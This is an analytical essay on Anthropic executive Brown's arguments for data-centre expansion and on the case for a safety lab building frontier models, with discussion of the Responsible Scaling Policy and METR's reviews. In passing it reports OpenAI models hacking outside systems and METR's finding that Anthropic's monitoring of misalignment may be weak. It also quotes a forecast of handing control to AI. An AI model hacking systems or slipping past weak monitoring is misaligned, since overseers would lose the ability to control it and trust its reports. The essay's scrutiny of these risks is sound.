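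The chip analyst Dylan Patel doubts that power will be the limit. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of one of his interviews, he says the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, and that memory and advanced chips will run short first. Anthropic's purchase of gas generators gives his view some support. In November 2026 the company took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of them for $3.4 billion, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). That is $2 billion per gigawatt, before fuel and installation, or about 4% of Huang's estimate for the whole facility. At that price, a lab that can't get a grid connection will buy generators. Power shortages may therefore delay data centres and make them dirtier more than they limit how many get built.

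When the Lightcone interviewers asked Brown whether the power should come from renewables or nuclear, he said yes to all of it and wished that nuclear were easier to build. For now, much of it is to come from natural gas. *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas* (Collins, 2026) reported in October that the company had disclosed its reliance on the fuel while preparing to go public.

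### Fourfold value and a twentyfold fall in price

Brown also told the ministers that the value frontier labs create is growing fourfold a year, and that a model comparable to last year's best now costs about 20 times less to use.

Revenue is the nearest available measure of value, though it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond what they pay. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, more than five times its level five months earlier, when it was about $9 billion. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, but one figure isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. Fourfold growth a year is therefore too low for Anthropic in that period, and it may or may not hold for the frontier labs as a group.

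Brown is right that prices are falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Whether the multiple is 20 depends on the task and on which models count as comparable, and Brown didn't specify either.

A twentyfold fall in the price of using a model is far more than the 1.7x a year from the 2020 study, but Hernandez and Brown counted the operations needed to train a network. Price also depends on the model's size, competition and the hardware. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

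A shortage can persist while prices fall, because customers respond by using more and many of them want this year's best model, which has no cheap equivalent yet.

### The people next door

While Brown and the other executives spoke in Chapel Hill, hundreds of people protested outside. One student told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*, that data centres were polluting water and air. Another protester, Melisande Timblin, a graduate of the university there, said the hundreds of jobs developers promise last only for the few years of construction. Activists held 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states in July 2026, and two-thirds of Americans told pollsters they would oppose one in their area. Dozens of local governments in North Carolina have adopted moratoriums or tighter zoning.

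Brown told the ministers that data centres bring jobs and taxes and, as Anthropic now designs them, "bring on more power to the grid", Axios reported. He also pointed to Anthropic's support for the administration's ratepayer pledge, which is meant to keep the cost of data centres' power off household bills. These are substantive answers on electricity, but his answer on jobs is weaker because the labour he said was short is construction labour, which is Timblin's point. None of his arguments addresses air pollution, and data centres that bring their own gas generators strengthen that objection.

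He told the ministers that any country that wants to join the build-out has a chance. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Anthropic would profit directly from the faster permits Brown recommends. *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (The Information, 2026) indicates how much compute it has committed to buy. A guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast estimated that compute costs the labs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that their latest models bring in well over that, so every delayed site costs Anthropic money. Brown's account of the shortage doesn't depend on his word, because Sevilla and others at Epoch AI describe much the same thing. But a shortage alone doesn't justify faster permits, since much of the benefit would go to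 Anthropic and its customers while the neighbours would bear the noise, water use and exhaust.

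## The case for a safety lab building frontier models, and the objections

The prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, which leaked in September 2026, warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also lays out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic usually justifies building technology it considers this dangerous by arguing that people who take the dangers seriously should be at the frontier. Brown has stated only parts of that argument, and the rest comes from Anthropic, its other founders and papers he co-signed.

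### What Brown asked for in 2020

Towards the end of his 2020 talk, Brown went through GPT-3's weaknesses. He thought some, such as its cost and outdated architecture, were solvable. He expected GPT-4 to share the others, which he described as limitations of deep learning in general. Nobody could tell what was going on inside the model, its confidence didn't match its accuracy, and an unusual prompt could produce very strange output. It had also picked up the biases of its training text, and it had been trained only to predict the next token, regardless of what the user wanted.

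He called work on them "the most obvious public good" because they slowed everybody down, and he wanted more researchers to do it. He also asked research groups to keep talking to each other so they could share good ideas and warn the rest if they found something worrying. For example, researchers on T5, a rival model from Google, had advised him by email while he was looking for ways to improve GPT-3.

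In the talk, Brown leaned, if anything, against the idea that people who care about safety must build the largest models. He didn't expect the next big model to fix these problems, and he thought any group could contribute. Training on human feedback has since made models much better at doing what users ask, but their opacity has been harder to deal with. In 2025 Brown called interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer, a "long-term bet". He said models weren't that scary yet but would be at some point.

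### Leaving OpenAI

On the Lightcone podcast, Brown recalled that OpenAI's safety and scaling groups both reported to Dario and Daniela Amodei, and that these were the people who took the scaling laws most seriously. According to InfoCaptor's transcript, they expected that "humanity will hand off control to transformative AI" at some point. They hoped such AI would share human aims but knew it might not, and they wanted an institution that could "handle the weight of that". Brown presented the handover as a forecast. He didn't say who would decide on it or whether people could refuse, and the interviewers didn't ask.

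It "wasn't clear at all" to Brown that leaving OpenAI was right for the world, though in hindsight it seemed to him a good choice. A co-founder, unidentified in Heuristica's transcript of the founders' conversation, also says he didn't know whether more AI labs would be good for the world, and that he argued for a long time for a nonprofit that would do only safety research. Brown's later view is weak evidence that leaving was good for the world, because he gave it when the company had begun to succeed, and commercial success doesn't settle whether the world is better off.

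Anthropic had an early version of Claude running in the chat program Slack about nine months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Brown said the company didn't know whether releasing it would be good for the world and hadn't thought much about how it would have a good effect at all. He drew the engineering lesson that the company had put off building the systems it needed to serve customers while it hesitated.

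### Five premises

At the G20 in 2026, Brown told ministers that Anthropic wants to make sure "things go well for everyone", as IANS reported. The argument from that aim to building frontier models needs at least five premises, and Brown has plainly stated only one.

| Premise | Has Brown said it himself? | Who else supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling will produce transformative AI | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | The other founders |
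| Others will build it whether or not Anthropic does | Not in any remark traceable to him | Other founders; a paper he co-signed describes the motives |
| Important safety work needs frontier models | No; his remark on interpretability comes closest | Anthropic and other founders; a paper he co-signed has relevant results |
| A lab at the frontier can change what others do | Not in any remark traceable to him | Dario Amodei and other founders |
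| The lab will hold back when safety requires it | Partly, in his praise of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Other founders |

The case for scaling is strong, as GPT-3 and its successors showed. The best objection is that Brown and his co-authors expected next-token prediction to hit limits. Labs responded by adding reinforcement learning, and progress did not slow. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Some of the objection still applies to tasks that are not well specified. Brown said in 2025 that Claude could do things a very senior engineer would struggle with, but was less good at knowing what work to do and needed a lot of hand-holding.

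### Would others have built it anyway?

Ganguli and colleagues, including Brown, wrote in "Predictability and Surprise" that developers build large models for money, scientific interest and prestige. Scaling laws strengthen the financial motive, because a company that can predict a model's loss takes less risk in training it. The events of 2022 also support the premise that other companies will build these models even if a safety lab does not. Anthropic held Claude back, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn, so Anthropic's restraint gained a few months at most.

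But the rival that went ahead was OpenAI, with a successor to GPT-3, which Brown had helped build there. Even Brown had been unsure before GPT-3 that scaling would keep working, but afterwards every lab knew that money spent on it would probably be well spent. Anthropic then added to the pressure on its rivals. One of the Lightcone interviewers said that Claude's share among Y Combinator's startups rose from single digits to between 20 and 30% after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, and Brown said the response to that model had persuaded Anthropic to go "much harder" on coding.

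Anthropic's defenders can answer that Google and Microsoft already had large models in 2020 and would have kept going. That is probably true, so GPT-3 more likely brought the race forward than caused it. But in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei says that slowing down by even a year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers used the time to advance alignment. By the same reasoning, anyone who brought the technology forward by a year did serious harm, even if it was coming anyway.

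Amodei's call for a slowdown also weakens the argument that others will build frontier models anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agrees that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If the heads of two leading labs want to slow down, whether the race continues depends partly on whether they can strike a deal that others will join. Ten days before Amodei's remarks appeared, Brown asked ministers for more data centres. The two positions are compatible, since chips can serve customers and run safety experiments as well as train larger models, but Brown did not make that case to the ministers.

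### Does safety research need frontier models?

In the founders' conversation, one speaker calls training on human feedback "the whole reason for scaling these models up". He says earlier models weren't smart enough for the technique to work. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued more broadly that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers can't study deception, for example, in a model that isn't capable of it.

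Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), again including Brown, tested something similar in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models of different sizes a long prompt made of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The benefits of such simple methods grew with model size, and the methods didn't reduce the large models' performance. But theRESULTS came from models with at most 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3, which had come out a year and a half earlier. The paper is therefore evidence that safety research needs large models, but not that it needs the largest ones.

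In two other cases, researchers developed a method on small systems and then needed a large model to find out whether it still worked. Brown and his co-authors developed learning from human preferences in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used a one-layer model to develop a method for finding concepts inside a network, and only later applied it to a full-sized Claude model.

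Safety researchers don't have to own a frontier model to study one. METR trains no frontier models, yet its November assessment drew on Anthropic's internal data. But METR needed Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions fall far short of the open lines of communication Brown asked for in 2020. A weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that safety researchers need a frontier lab to give them access, and a lab founded by safety researchers is more likely to do so.

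### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a lab which refuses to build the technology proves nothing to those who do. If a lab competes successfully and is also safe, the others lose their excuse for not doing the same, and customers, recruits and regulators push them to copy it. The founders call this a "race to the top", and one of them compares it to a carmaker that invents seat belts and lets other carmakers use them. Another says that people who fail nobly for the sake of purity leave the decisions to those who don't care about safety.

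Their main evidence is that the three most prominent AI companies had policies like the Responsible Scaling Policy within months of its publication. Another founder says other labs copied Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, "almost immediately". That example is weaker, because a researcher who helped start such tests at a rival lab recalls that all three leading companies adopted them in the summer of 2022, apparently without Anthropic's prompting.

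Competition can also spread worse practices, and voluntary standards suit the companies that write them. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a good test of how far this influence goes. Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Each company promises "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The protections are also meant to cover AI getting into systems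 without its makers intending it (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and said he would appoint about ten people to oversee it. The signatories left open turning the steps into law.

Brown's White House panel took place the same day. Neither Rugaber and colleagues nor Basu quotes him, and there is no reliable record of what he said about safety there. Amodei told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that the accord was only "a start".

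Six competing companies accepted outside audits, roughly as the founders' theory predicts. But some had already taken or promised the same steps, and Basu describes the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Those failures, which included OpenAI's models hacking outside systems, may explain the signatures better than Anthropic's example does. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the harm. Trump promised on the day of the signing never to stifle the technology.

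Brown's work in Washington shows that Anthropic and the administration influence each other. Anthropic had clashed with the administration over national security and AI safeguards, and in August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company as a supply-chain risk. In September, Lutnick told Axios, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He did not say what Anthropic had done. Later that month, Anthropic got a meeting that a small research nonprofit would have struggled to get. According to the Korean news report *美상무장관·국방부CTO, 앤트로픽 임원과 AI 안전문제 논의* (정, 2026), Lutnick and the Pentagon's technology chief discussed AI safety with an Anthropic executive, apparently Brown.

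### The "holy document"

Everything above depends on Anthropic being willing to stop, or at least slow down, when it should. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its main commitment to do so. Amodei and Paul Christiano first discussed it in late 2022. They first considered capping scale at one point until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then replaced the cap with a series of thresholds. At each threshold, the company tests whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if so, tightens its safety and security measures. Christiano designed the general scheme outside Anthropic, because other companies would be less likely to adopt a rival's idea.

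Brown called the RSP "the holy document for Anthropic" and compared it to the US Constitution, which he thinks protects the country partly because every American would be angry if someone violated it. He also finds it useful as head of compute, when he deals with outsiders who expect AI to advance slowly. He can tell them that extreme safety measures aren't needed until "stuff gets really intense". This lets people agree on what to do now even if they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

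This works only if the company can recognise the intense moment. One founder points out that it is easy to show that a model can do something dangerous but hard to show that it can't, since an untried trick might bring out the ability. Jared Kaplan says in the same conversation that drawing the lines has been much harder than he expected, because a big grey area lies between clearly safe and clearly dangerous.

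Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. In the original 2023 version, it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that unilateral promise in Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. It now promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, broadly when it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It lists stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and it publishes regular risk reports and provides for outside review of them. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while others carried on.

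Kaplan's reason exposes a conflict in the argument. As Anthropic becomes more certain that others will build the technology anyway, it sees less point in stopping alone, and its promise to hold back becomes less reliable. Brown compared the document to the US Constitution, which is much harder to amend. But he made the comparison more than a year before the change, and he said then that the document was worth "a lot of iterations".

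METR's review of one of the new risk reports supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, gave METR's best guess that the claim was right. Few companies invite outsiders to check such a claim and then let them publish criticism. But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

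The November assessment makes this more worrying. METR attributed most of the faster progress at Anthropic to AI's help with research, and said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Brown had told the Lightcone a year earlier that speeding up Anthropic's own engineers was a "top top priority". On 10 November the company disclosed in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expects of future models, it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, Anthropic is losing that protection about twice as fast as before.
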